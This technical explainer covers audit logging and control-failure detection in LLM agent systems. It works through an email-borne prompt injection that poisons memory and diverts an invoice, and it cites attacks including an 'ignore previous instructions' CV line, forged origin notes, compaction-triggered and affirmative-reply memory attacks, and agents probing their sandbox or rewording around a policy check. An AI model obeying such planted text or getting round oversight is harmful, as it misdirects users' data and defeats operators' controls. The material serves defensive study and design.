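# Audit logging and detection of security-control failures in LLM systems

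## The parts of an LLM system and what it means for a control to fail

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Companies build assistants around these models that read a user's mail, look things up, remember facts from week to week, and act through other software, for instance by sending an email. These assistants also read text from strangers, some of whom write it to influence what the assistant does. Operators therefore put protections around the model and log what the system did. Audit logging means keeping that log in a form that lets someone later establish what happened, on whose authority, and whether the protections worked.

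### The harness and what passes through it

The model in an LLM system only produces output. The code around it, called the harness, assembles its input, runs its tool calls, and reads and writes its memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message into one list and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run an operation such as searching a mailbox. After a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the result to the list and queries the model again. Every effect on the outside world therefore goes through the harness, which can block it.

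A turn is one pass of this cycle, in which the harness assembles an input, the model answers, and the harness runs any resulting tool calls. Vendors use the word more broadly. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls, and Anthropic does the same in the glossary for its coding agent, Claude Code. The narrower unit suits a log better because each pass has its own input, and an investigator wants to know which text the model had received when it requested a particular call.

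Some of that input comes from retrieval, in which the harness searches a collection (a mailbox, a company's documents, the web) and copies matching passages into the input. Some comes from persistent memory, which holds entries that the harness saves in one session (a conversation with its own history) and loads in a later one. When a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) treats all of these as transfers of state between stores and argues that serious failures happen at the transfers, where a harness can let in unchecked text or lose track of where text came from.

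A harness can track the origins of its input by treating it as segments, pieces of text that each have one origin and their own identifier. An email or a user's message is a segment. A summary is a new segment, and its lineage is the recorded list of segments the harness made it from. Each segment also has an integrity label that shows how far its origin deserves trust: 0 for outside text, 1 for the user and 2 for the operator. The safe rule is to give a summary the lowest label among its sources. Shah and Kathrotia note the drawback that one untrusted email then marks the whole summary as untrusted.

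### Indirect prompt injection

The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and it may mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV, and the CV contains a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and call this candidate the best fit. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described the general attack, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the conversation plants instructions in text the application is likely to read. On InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an agent built on a frontier model of the time followed such instructions in about a quarter of the test cases.

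The planted text has to reach the model first. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for showing what happens after retrieval but not whether an ordinary query would retrieve the text. Email largely removes that obstacle, because anyone can send a message to an inbox that an assistant reads. The paper cites a real case, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which attackers could use a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without interacting directly with the user.

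The attacker considered here can write text that the agent reads and use it to influence what the agent saves to memory, but cannot alter the harness or the log store. Shah and Kathrotia make the same assumptions, and they leave a compromised harness and an operator who rewrites the log out of scope. An email from the attacker can still include a forged note claiming that its text came from the user, trigger a flood of events, or steer the agent towards an unlogged channel. The model may also misreport what it read, so the harness has to write the log records itself.

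Whether the harness is out of the model's reach depends on how the operator builds it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested coding agents that could run shell commands inside a container. In one run, the agent listed the container's processes and saw the program enforcing its limits. In another, the agent printed four vendors' access keys, which the test harness had left in its environment by mistake. No agent used another vendor's key, but in both runs the agent got closer to the harness than the design intended.

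### A worked case

An email assistant serves user u17, who belongs to tenant T1. A tenant is a customer organisation whose data the operator keeps separate from everyone else's. One of the assistant's protections is a memory gate, a check in the harness that should reject any memory entry derived from outside text unless the user confirms it. The gate's recorded decision on a proposed entry is called its admission decision.

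1. In session s1 the assistant reads an email from outside, segment seg-41, with integrity label 0. The email tells the assistant to remember a new address for invoices.
2. The model summarises the email. The harness stores the summary as segment seg-44 and, through a fault, gives it label 1, as though u17 had written it.
3. The assistant proposes to save the new address. The gate checks seg-44, finds the label for user text, and admits the entry as memory m-9 without asking u17.
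4. Nine days later, in session s2, the harness retrieves m-9 and places it in the model's input.
5. The model asks for tool call c-5, and the harness emails an invoice to the attacker.

The attacker has nothing left to do by the day of the loss, and m-9 looks like the user's own preference. Shah and Kathrotia cite a similar case from tests, in which a web agent saved instructions from one manipulated product page and later recalled them on other sites.

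### Attempts, blocks, violations and failures

A log can use a single heading, such as "security event", for four different things. The arrival of seg-41 is an attempted attack, whatever happens next. The operator learns from it that somebody outside is hostile, which was likely anyway, but learns nothing about the assistant's protections.

If the harness had given seg-44 the label 0, the gate would have refused the entry, and the log would contain an attack that a control stopped. A security control is a mechanism outside the model that is meant to prevent a class of actions or require approval for it, and a refusal is evidence that the control is working. Dhuri's experiment shows the difference between forbidden requests that agents attempt and those that reach the service. A gate with no model in it stood between the agents and a mock web service. In 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, an agent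 tried to send forbidden requests, 11 in all, and the gate blocked every one. In 45 runs without the gate, requests of the same kind reached the service in 7, and the service itself rejected 3 of those. An increase in blocks next month could therefore come from more attackers or a new model that tries more things, and would not mean that the gate had got worse.

Suppose u17 asks the assistant to forward T1's customer list to a private address. The operator's rules forbid it, but nobody has built a check on where such lists go, and the harness sends the list. This is a policy violation, an action or data flow that the rules forbid whether or not any control was meant to stop it. It may call for a new control or a conversation with u17, but no existing mechanism malfunctioned. Designers often leave such gaps deliberately. For example, the sandbox that Codex puts around its own shell tool does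 not cover tools from outside servers, which must enforce their own limits, according to Bolin.

A control failure is an event that a working control would have made impossible, or the absence of a control that should have run. An attempted attack or a policy violation doesn't by itself show a control failure, because attempts also reach well-defended systems and violations can occur where there was never a control. The admission of m-9 is a control failure because a working gate admits no unconfirmed entries derived from outside text, so a single such entry proves that something is broken. The security standard for payment cards likewise treats the failure of a control as something to detect in its own right. Whether c-5 counts as a second control failure depends on whether the operator had also put a check in front of the email tool. If not, c-5 is only a policy violation, however much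 harm it does.

The gate's code did exactly what its programmers intended with the label it received, but the protection as a whole, the labelling together with the check that relies on it, failed. The failure is hard to see because the admission decision looks correct on its own, showing a segment with label 1 and a satisfied rule. Only the lineage, which leads from seg-44 back to seg-41 and its label 0, reveals the problem.

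Faults like this one are mostly ordinary bugs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 446 published security advisories about the source code of a single agent, OpenClaw, and sorts such weaknesses by the component at fault. One category covers prompt builders and memory writers that let outside text reach the model as though it were trusted. The paper also describes permission gates that run only after the action they should have prevented. Advisories record flaws in code, not attacks that exploited them, so the collection shows how controls can fail but not how often they fail in use.

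The word "impossible" in the definition excludes some useful protections. In one mode of Claude Code, for example, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Such a reviewer makes bad actions rarer, but its operator should expect some to get past it. Its error rate needs watching, though a single miss doesn't mean the same thing as a single m-9.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not a control

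An operator could also write "Never save payment details that come from an email" in the prompt. The model would read that sentence alongside the attacker's, and its answer would depend on both. Anthropic's documentation on permissions states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that instructions in a prompt shape only what the model tries to do. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the risk list of the software-security organisation OWASP, also warns developers against using the system prompt as a security control.

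Prompt rules change behaviour, but the change varies with the model and with what else is in the input. Dhuri gave four coding agents the same 278-word file of rules, two of which clashed on the test tasks. Three agents followed the task and one followed the other rule. A run-script error kept Dhuri from testing whether the file restrained agents at the web-service boundaries without a gate, so the experiment supports the claim about varying interpretation better than any claim about security. Compaction can also remove prompt rules. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which it preserved on average only 17 percent of the constraints that users had stated.

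*When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) reports that 84–96 percent of the security rules in agents' instruction files lacked a matching control in the harness. Yan collected 481 public files named CLAUDE.md, in which developers write standing instructions for Claude Code. A program picked out 4,661 passages containing words such as "must", "never" or "do not", and a language model classed 870 of them as security rules. The model then judged whether a control built into Claude Code could apply each rule without extra code. For example, a permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls match commands and file paths and cannot read what a commit contains.

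Two security practitioners labelled 180 of the passages without seeing the model's answers or each other's. How many rules have a match turned out to depend mainly on how closely the control has to fit:

| Standard for a match | Rules with a match | Rules without |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, told to count doubtful cases as matches | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| One practitioner, loose reading | 14.3% | 85.7% |
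| Both practitioners after settling disagreements, strict reading | 4.4% | 95.6% |

Yan uses the strict figure as the main estimate, with a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 6.7 percent for rules with a match. It is also the figure that fits the definition of a control, since a setting that blocks every release does not enforce "release only when I ask".

Yan checked which controls Claude Code's documentation offers, not which ones each project had switched on, and did not count hooks (scripts that a developer attaches to the harness) or checks in a team's build system. Some rules counted as unmatched may therefore be enforced elsewhere, and some matched rules may have no control in use. The keyword search caught about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of files that an annotator read in full, and most of the rules came from recent, little-known projects. In a second collection of files,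 the language model found matches for 25.1 percent of the rules. Even so, most written rules in both collections had no matching built-in control, and a developer could not have told from the wording which ones did.

### Debugging traces and audit logs

Most teams already keep traces, which record prompts, tool calls and timings so that developers can find out why a run was slow or went wrong. An audit log is for someone who must decide, perhaps months later, whether the system followed its rules and, if not, who was responsible.

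A developer investigating a slow search loses little if the tracing tool samples one run in ten or drops failed attempts, but those attempts may be what an auditor most needs to see. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, retries with changed wording and gets a person's approval the second time. If the log contains only the sent message, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got round the policy. A missing field can even make a rule undecidable, meaning that the log doesn't show whether the system followed it. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. Because the logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, the checker flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

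Shah and Kathrotia also compared log formats on 240 controlled runs, half of them with a planted fault. Records in the style of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for traces, exposed 23.3 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 35.0 percent of the clean runs. Shah and Kathrotia's own format, which adds labels, lineage and approvals, exposed 98.3 percent of the faults with no false alarms. They chose both the faults and the log fields, so the gap would probably not be the same size in live attacks. However, the faults that the OpenTelemetry-style records missed include the kind in the worked case, where untrusted text passes through memory into a later action.

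An audit log also needs more protection than a transcript. Anthropic's glossary describes Claude Code's transcript as a file, by default in the user's home directory, which the program reads to resume a conversation. That location is sensible for a working file, but it makes the transcript poor evidence because a process with the user's rights can ordinarily rewrite it. An audit log belongs in a store that the agent cannot modify, and it has to last long enough to be useful. If the operator of the email assistant deletes traces after seven days, the record of session s1 is gone two days before c-5 sends the invoice.

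## The record that every logged event shares

When u17 complains about the misdirected invoice, the operator of the email assistant has to find out whether a control should have stopped tool call c-5. The operator does this by checking the log against a rule, such as "the email tool requires the user's prior approval". These rules determine what a log record has to contain. To check the approval rule, the operator needs to see which tool ran, when and with what arguments, whether u17 had approved those arguments by then, and whether the harness had already used that approval for an earlier email.

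### Kept, broken or undecidable

Nian and colleagues limit their analysis to structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields. A check has three possible verdicts: the system kept the rule, the system broke it, or the log lacks the information to decide, which they write as ⊥. Here is how the approval rule could come out for c-5, with times made up for the example:

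| What the log holds about c-5 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Email tool ran at 10:02; u17 approved the same arguments at 10:01; no earlier use of that approval | Kept |
| Email tool ran at 10:02; the approval field contains "none" | Broken |
| Email tool ran at 10:02; u17 approved the same arguments at 10:05 | Broken |
| Email tool ran and u17 approved the same arguments; the records have no times | Undecidable |
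| Email tool ran at 10:02; the records have no approval field | Undecidable |

The second and last rows differ only in whether the harness wrote the word "none". Without that word, an investigator can't tell whether nobody approved the call or the approval wasn't logged. Nian and colleagues encounter the same ambiguity with whole phases of a run, and suggest that a log may need explicit markers where each phase begins and ends. A single field is easier to fix because the harness can always fill it in, using "none" or "not required" where appropriate.

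Their main formal result concerns the last two rows. For a rule π, let F be the set of fields needed to decide it, and let S be the steps whose records could supply those fields (here the email calls and the approvals). If some field in F is missing from the records of every step in S, the verdict on π is ⊥, because any other verdict requires the records across S to include every field in F.

Nian and colleagues concede that the result isn't deep, but it matters because a field missing from the log format makes the rule undecidable for every email the assistant sends, whereas a lost record does so for only one. Logging more emails doesn't help, and nobody can fill the gap later if the missing fact left no other trace. They also tested a way to work out which agent wrote which part of a text after the log is lost, using statistical marks hidden in the text. The method attributed 82 to 87 percent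 of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) correctly, but it cannot show whether anybody approved an action.

A rule that requires approval for emails also depends on an identifier that ties each approval to an email. Suppose the log shows two emails and one approval, each with its time and user, but no such identifier. An investigator then knows that one email lacked approval, but not which one. The identifier is easy to leave out because each record looks complete without it. For some rules, no list of fields is enough. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, which requires a judgement about meaning.

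### Five dimensions of auditability

A verdict on one rule is only part of what an audit has to deliver. Nian and colleagues write the complete result as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c the context in which it happened, ν the verdict, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee that protects the evidence from alteration. Each part corresponds to one dimension of auditability:

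| Dimension | Auditor's question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the system do? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the needed fields that each recorded action has |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the log, such as retries and approvals; length of the phases that are missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the log can decide; delay before a violation becomes visible |
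| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to the principal; average length of the recovered chain |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the log? | Strength of the protection against alteration; time needed to verify it |

Each dimension has two measures, one for whether the evidence exists and one for how good it is, and a log can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the assistant sends ten emails, and a proper record of each consists of the recipient, text, principal and approval. A log with only the recipients covers all ten actions but has a quarter of the fields. Likewise, a log that covers 90 percent of a run's phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

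These measures are harder to apply to a live system than to a test. Calculating the share of actions that were logged requires the total number of actions, which an operator can't get from the log alone. A test with known actions provides that total, as does an independent source such as the mail server's list of sent messages. Nian and colleagues don't say what share is good enough, and they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system. They argue informally that the five dimensions suffice. The list is most useful for finding gaps in a proposed log format before the harness starts writing logs.

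### The fields, group by group

Shah and Kathrotia propose one record format for every transfer of state in the harness. They distinguish eight kinds of event: the arrival of outside text, the assembly of the model's input, compaction, a memory write, a merge of memory entries, an action, a rollback to an earlier state, and the delegation of a task to another agent. All eight share six groups of fields. The table shows their values at the point in session s1 when the harness stores the summary seg-44.

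| Group of fields | Values for the creation of seg-44 |
|---|---|
| Event type, step, session, time, hash of the previous record | Compaction; step 6; s1; 09:14:07; hash of the record for step 5 |
| Acting component, principal, authorization | Harness, using text from the model; u17; none required |
| Input segments with hashes and labels | seg-41; its hash; integrity 0 |
| Output segments with hashes and labels | seg-44; its hash; integrity 1 |
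| Checks and their results, constraints in force | No label check; no user constraints |
| Snapshot and cache identifiers | Not applicable |

The fault is visible in this record alone. A summary should get the lowest integrity label among its sources, but this one has label 1 and its only source has label 0. A program that compared the two labels would have found the problem nine days before the assistant sent the invoice. A log of tool calls would not have included this record, because writing the summary involved no tool.

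**Event type, time and position.** The harness has to supply a time for each record because the approval rule contains the word "prior". The step number and session place the event within a run. Each record also stores a hash of the previous record. A hash is a short value computed from data that changes if the data changes, so this links the records into a chain that makes later alterations detectable and preserves the order of events within one log when two machines' clocks disagree.

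**Actor, principal and authorization.** The actor is the component that performed the operation, and the principal is the person, tenant or service on whose authority it ran. Neither identifies who wrote the text involved. The assistant saves m-9 on u17's authority, but the address came from the attacker, so a log with a single "user" field would attribute the attacker's address to u17. For authorization, Shah and Kathrotia record the approval's identifier and the number of times the harness has acted on it. They include the count because an agent that retries a step or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times, even if each attempt uses a new single-use token. A rollback can remove the count if it is kept in the transcript, so the transcript is a poor place for it.

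**Input and output segments.** The record gives each segment an identifier, a hash of its content, an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The confidentiality label marks how sensitive the data are and is used by rules against leaks. The full text stays in the content store, which is separate and has restricted access. Because every output lists its inputs, an investigator can follow the lineage from c-5 back to m-9, seg-44 and seg-41. Gaps in the lineage can let leaks through. In a study of shared memory for data analysis that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a control that relied on lineage blocked the measured leaks only once the system recorded 75 to 90 percent of the lineage.

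**Checks and constraints.** The record lists which checks ran, what each returned, and whether each was deterministic or used a model. A deterministic check gives the same answer when repeated on the same fields. A model-based check may not, and an attacker's text can mislead it, so the harness also keeps the check's prompt and output for review. The record also includes the constraints and obligations in force at the time. Without them, an auditor can see what an agent did but not what it failed to do. On one coding benchmark, unfulfilled obligations outnumbered forbidden actions.

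**Snapshots and caches.** The snapshot and cache fields apply to actions and rollbacks. A server that runs a model often caches intermediate results for text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which cached leftovers from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. No one could have explained those decisions from the request alone. The record therefore ties each snapshot of the environment, transcript and memory to a cache identifier. When a commercial model service hides its cache, as many do, the harness can only note that the identifier is unavailable.

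### Why the harness writes the record

A model's account of what it read and why it acted is unreliable, especially when the input contains an attacker's text. The harness copied the email into the input and issued the tool call, so it can record both events without relying on the model's account.

Origins are particularly easy to fake if the log takes them from text. When Shah and Kathrotia replayed existing agent logs, a single planted line defeated a naive origin check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They closed the loophole by matching each tool result to the call that the harness had issued and ignoring any description of the result's origin in its own text. With this fix, an email whose text gives u17 as its source still gets label 0, because the mail-reading tool returned it.

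Protecting a record against alteration does not correct an account that was wrong when the system wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on agent traces and related foundations, therefore treats how a record came about and how well it resists modification as separate attributes. A signed entry containing the model's explanation of c-5 proves that the model gave that explanation, but not that the explanation was true.

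Harness records can be wrong too, because a harness with a bug logs the incorrect result. The label 1 on seg-44 accurately records what the harness did but gives the wrong source for the text. The format therefore keeps the inputs next to the result, so another program can recompute the label later.

### How well the format finds faults

For their comparison of log formats on 240 runs, Shah and Kathrotia built a version of the harness code in Python. The 120 clean runs included approved privileged actions, compactions, merges of memory, delegations and proper rollbacks, which gave a bad checker plenty of opportunity for false alarms. Each of the other 120 contained a planted fault from one of six families, with 20 runs per family:

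- outside text with a forged statement of its own origin
- a compaction that drops a user's constraint, sometimes by paraphrasing it away
- a merge of memory entries that gives a claim more authority than its source had
- an approval used again after a rollback
- a rollback that leaves old cache state on the model server
- a delegated agent that breaks limits on its permissions or on untrusted data

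They then compared how many faults a checker could find using each kind of log, how often it raised a false alarm on a clean run, and how often it identified the exact step where a fault began.

| Log | Faults found | False alarms | Right step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Common record, deterministic checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
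| Common record, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The first two rows show that a checker that has to answer yes or no can get undecidable cases wrong. The OpenTelemetry-style log had no lasting record of approvals, so the checker flagged privileged actions that users had approved. The checker for tool calls raised no false alarms, but it found only 20 of the 120 faults, missing reused approvals, stale caches and untrusted text that passed through memory.

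Deterministic checks on the common record found 110 of the 120 failures. The ten they missed were all compactions in which paraphrasing removed a constraint without dropping any identifier that a program could match. Adding a model-based check brought the total found to 118. Most of the benefit came from recording the right fields and comparing them with ordinary code. This is encouraging for operators who don't want to pay for a second model call at every step.

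Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields and measured how often a fault could still be traced to the right step from the log. Without segment lineage, the rate fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. It fell to 65.0 percent without authorization and cache identifiers, and to 83.3 percent without the comparison of constraints before and after compaction. They report no detection rates for these reduced formats, so it is unknown how many faults a checker would still have noticed.

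These drops seem to reflect how the test was built more than the relative importance of the fields. The losses of 60, 40 and 18 runs add up to 118, exactly the number that the full format traced correctly. This would be expected if each planted fault depended on a single group of fields, with three fault families relying on lineage, two on authorization or cache identifiers, and one on the constraint comparison. In that case, a different mix of faults would have changed the ranking.

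The same concern applies to the 98.3 percent, since Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields. The experiment supports the claim that a log without lineage or approvals cannot expose faults that show up only there. It is much weaker evidence of how many real failures the format would catch, because those include kinds that nobody thought to plant. Even if the 120 clean runs were a random sample of real traffic, which they weren't, the absence of false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5 percent. At that rate, an assistant with 10,000 runs a day could produce 250 false alarms in that time.

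An operator can adopt the format in four stages. Shah and Kathrotia would start by logging actions and their approvals, then label incoming segments and carry their identifiers through memory writes. The third stage is to record lineage and constraints whenever the harness compacts text or merges memories, and the fourth is to add the cache identifiers. Tracing the invoice in the worked case back to the email requires the first three stages, because the link from the summary seg-44 to seg-41 is only recorded in the third.

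### What OpenTelemetry covers

An operator's existing OpenTelemetry traces may already contain some of this record. OpenTelemetry records each timed operation as a span, whose fields are called attributes. The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* always requires only two attributes for a model call, the operation name and the provider. It requires others under certain conditions, such as a conversation identifier when one is available, and recommends token counts, model settings and the reason the model stopped. Input messages, output messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, so a default installation may record that the model responded without recording the input it received. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, and an identifier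 for the data source.

| Part of the common record | Closest OpenTelemetry attributes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Type, time and position | Operation name, span times, conversation identifier | Link to the previous record |
| Actor and authorization | Agent name, identifier and version | Approvals and the number of times used |
| Input segments | Input messages (opt-in), data source | Trust and sensitivity labels for each segment |
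| Output segments | Output messages (opt-in), response identifier | Labels and lineage |
| Checks and constraints | Error type, reason the model stopped | Constraints before and after compaction |
| Snapshots and caches | Numbers of cached tokens | Identifiers that tie a snapshot to a cache |

Turning on message content capture helps an investigator who reads the conversation, but it does little for a program that checks rules, because the text of seg-41 would appear in the input without a label saying it came from outside. OpenTelemetry also lets the software that produces the spans filter or shorten the messages, and a hash of shortened text won't match the hash of the original.

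The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice at the old address, directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* counted 123 open issues there in May 2026. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, the repository marks the conventions as in development, and they now cover retrievals, memory operations and tool execution as well as model calls. OpenTelemetry advises that existing software not switch to newer versions by default, so two services in the same company may use different names for the same attribute. A checker that recognizes only one name will find the field missing in records that use the other, which makes the rule undecidable. Including the format version in every record avoids this problem.

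The memory operations supply only part of the record that the worked case needs. Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a monitoring product that accepts these spans, lists operations to create, update, delete and search memory records, and to create or delete whole stores. The attributes identify the store and the record, count the records affected, and can hold the search query and the content. For m-9, the span would show a new record in u17's store containing an address for invoices. No listed attribute holds the source segments, an integrity label or the gate's admission decision, so a preference that u17 had really expressed would produce the same span. Latitude does link every change to the session that caused it, so a person who already suspected m-9 could go back to s1 and read the email there, but a program searching thousands of entries would find nothing in the spans to distinguish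 the bad ones.

Operators can use both formats. Shah and Kathrotia note that a harness can emit their records as spans through existing tracing software, with the missing fields added as attributes. But tracing systems often discard data on purpose, so the route those spans take affects whether the records are kept.

### Why a sampled trace is not an audit log

Sampling, which keeps only some of the traces to save money, works well for estimating averages. For example, a tenth of the tool calls gives a fair estimate of how often the gate blocks a call.

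Searching for a control failure is different because a single event can be decisive. If the operator keeps one trace in ten at random, there is a 10 percent chance of retaining the record of m-9's admission. Tracing the invoice back to the email requires records from both sessions, s1 and s2, and the chance of having both is 1 percent if the system samples sessions independently.

Sampling also means that an event missing from the log may still have happened. The approval rule requires an earlier approval for every email. If the system samples individual events and the log contains an email without an approval, the harness may have skipped the approval or the sampler may have dropped it, so the verdict is ⊥. Keeping or dropping whole sessions solves this for rules that concern one session, but not for rules about memory, which carries information between sessions.

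A better sampling rule would have to recognise the important traces in time. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that can matter for sampling decisions and should be available when a span starts: the operation, provider, requested model, and server address and port. None of these distinguishes the turn that saved m-9 from a harmless one. Waiting until each session ends and keeping only those with errors would also miss s1, which ended without an error and whose importance became apparent nine days later.

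Audit records therefore have to bypass the sampler. The operator can keep sampling prompts and timings for debugging, and put the trace identifier in each audit record so that an investigator can find the matching trace if it still exists.

### The cost of keeping every record

Shah and Kathrotia timed their recording code over 20,000 calls, 2,500 for each kind of event. Median times for seven of the eight kinds were between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds. The median for compaction was 81.6 microseconds, because the code compares identifiers before and after the rewrite, and the slowest one percent of compaction calls took at least 150.2 microseconds. Even if every event took as long as the median compaction, recording a million events a day would use under 90 seconds of computing time.

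These times exclude model-based checks and content scanning. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that intercepts each tool call, sends it to a separate service for scanning and a policy decision, and writes a signed record. That is several hundred times slower, but still short compared with the one to thirty seconds a model typically takes to answer.

The records averaged 524 bytes, ranging from 421 for incoming text to 711 for an action. At the average size, one million events a day would take up 524 megabytes daily, or about 191 gigabytes a year. If every event were an action, the yearly total would be 260 gigabytes.

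Real records may well be larger. The 524 bytes are a plain average over the eight kinds of event in a test, and the records for assembling the model's input averaged only 499 bytes, which leaves room for only a few segments. The common SHA-256 hash takes 64 characters as text, so each segment might need 100 bytes with its identifier and labels, and an input of 100 segments would add 10 kilobytes to its record. If a fifth of the million daily events were of that kind, the log would grow by about 2.5 gigabytes a day, or 920 gigabytes a year. The harness can reduce this by recording only the segments that changed since the previous turn.

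The full text takes additional storage, and pointing to segments instead of copying them reduces it considerably. Suppose a session has 20 turns and each adds 4 kilobytes of new text to the input. Storing every segment once takes 80 kilobytes. A trace that copies the whole input at every turn takes 840 kilobytes, because it stores the first segment 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on. Screenshots take much more space than either. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a thousand events with one screenshot each take hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. An email assistant rarely needs screenshots, so its operator has little reason to save money on the records themselves.

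## Recording memory writes

The write that created m-9 needs the fullest record of any event in the assistant's log. A memory entry can influence every later session that loads it, while a tool call acts only once. The write is also the last time the harness has the email, the summary and the proposed entry together. By session s2, the harness has only a short statement about where invoices go.

### How far one planted text travels

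In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a text in a single tool result and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks over many sessions. Their benchmark has 155 such runs across office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, and supports five open-source memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. In one example, which closely resembles the worked case, an email misstates a user's preference so that invoices go to another address.

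The table covers the 93 runs that stay within one type of task. The agent used GPT-5.6-Luna, and another model had tuned the planted text to each memory system.

| Memory system | Text stored | Attack worked in the same session | Attack worked in a later session | Poisoned retrievals that included a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 19.4% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 4.3% | 30.1% | 37.3% |
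| Letta | 95.7% | 25.8% | 50.5% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 9.7% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 24.7% | 66.7% | 52.3% |

In roughly three quarters or more of the runs, the attacker did not achieve their goal in the session that read the text, so an operator watching that session would have seen nothing wrong. The two success columns aren't quite comparable, because a run counts as a later success if the attack works in any of up to 34 later sessions. Untuned texts succeeded about as often as tuned ones in the session that read them (21 to 25 percent), but less often in later sessions (15 to 46 percent).

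The attack succeeded most reliably at the storage stage. When Yang and colleagues first filled memory with about 50 harmless conversations, four of the five systems still stored the attacker's text in over 95 percent of runs, but only 5 to 44 percent of later sessions retrieved it. A log that starts at retrieval would miss entries that no session has loaded yet.

These rates depend heavily on the harness. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model with a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases. Averaged across attack types, the malicious instruction entered OpenClaw's memory in 34 percent of cases and HERMES's in 67 percent. When it did, it affected a related request in a new session 17 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 65 percent on HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the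 start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches memory only when the model requests it. The test used only one model and delivered emails and web pages as blocks marked untrusted instead of through real tools, so the rates in actual use may differ.

Fully recording only the writes whose sources a prompt-injection filter has flagged would save effort, but it could leave some attacks without a full record. The best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tried caught 84 percent of attacks with detectable patterns, such as explicit commands, but only 42.5 percent of those without them. If the attacker's email simply stated that invoices now go to a new address, the filter would have little to detect.

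### From candidate text to deletion

| Step | What happens | Fields to record |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate text | Something prompts the harness or the model to save part of a conversation | Trigger, session and turn; source segments with hashes and labels |
| Extraction | A model rewrites the text as a short fact | Model and prompt version; hash of the result; the segments behind each fact |
| Admission decision | The gate admits or refuses the fact | Verdict; rule version; label the gate used; user confirmation |
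| Stored entry | The harness saves the fact | Entry identifier and version; writer; principal; scope; content hash; label and what assigned it |
| Merge or update | The harness combines or replaces entries | New version; input entries; entries superseded; labels before and after |
| Deletion | The harness removes an entry | Entry and version; hash of the removed text; who requested it and why; entries derived from it |

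The log needs a separate field for what triggered each memory write, because many writes happen without a user request. Dash and colleagues distinguish four triggers: an explicit instruction to remember something, a standing rule in the system prompt to save useful information, compaction, and the agent turning a completed task into a reusable procedure. Attackers can trigger compaction by sending long text, and can repeat a claim so that the summarising model treats it as important. This method got the claim into memory in 45 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 85 percent on HERMES. If the log records the trigger as "context limit reached" and an email as the largest segment, an investigator has a reason to examine that email.

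The record of an admission decision needs to include the version of the rule the gate applied, because the operator may change the gate between the write and the investigation. It also needs to include the label the gate used, which may differ from the correct one. The record of a refused candidate has the same fields, except for the entry identifier.

A "yes" somewhere in the conversation is weak evidence that u17 agreed to save an address. One attack that Dash and colleagues tested plants an instruction that takes effect when the user next gives a common affirmative reply. It was their most successful attack on OpenClaw, causing a memory write in 68 percent of cases. The harness should therefore show u17 the exact entry and ask whether to save it, then log the question's identifier, the hash of the displayed text, and the answer.

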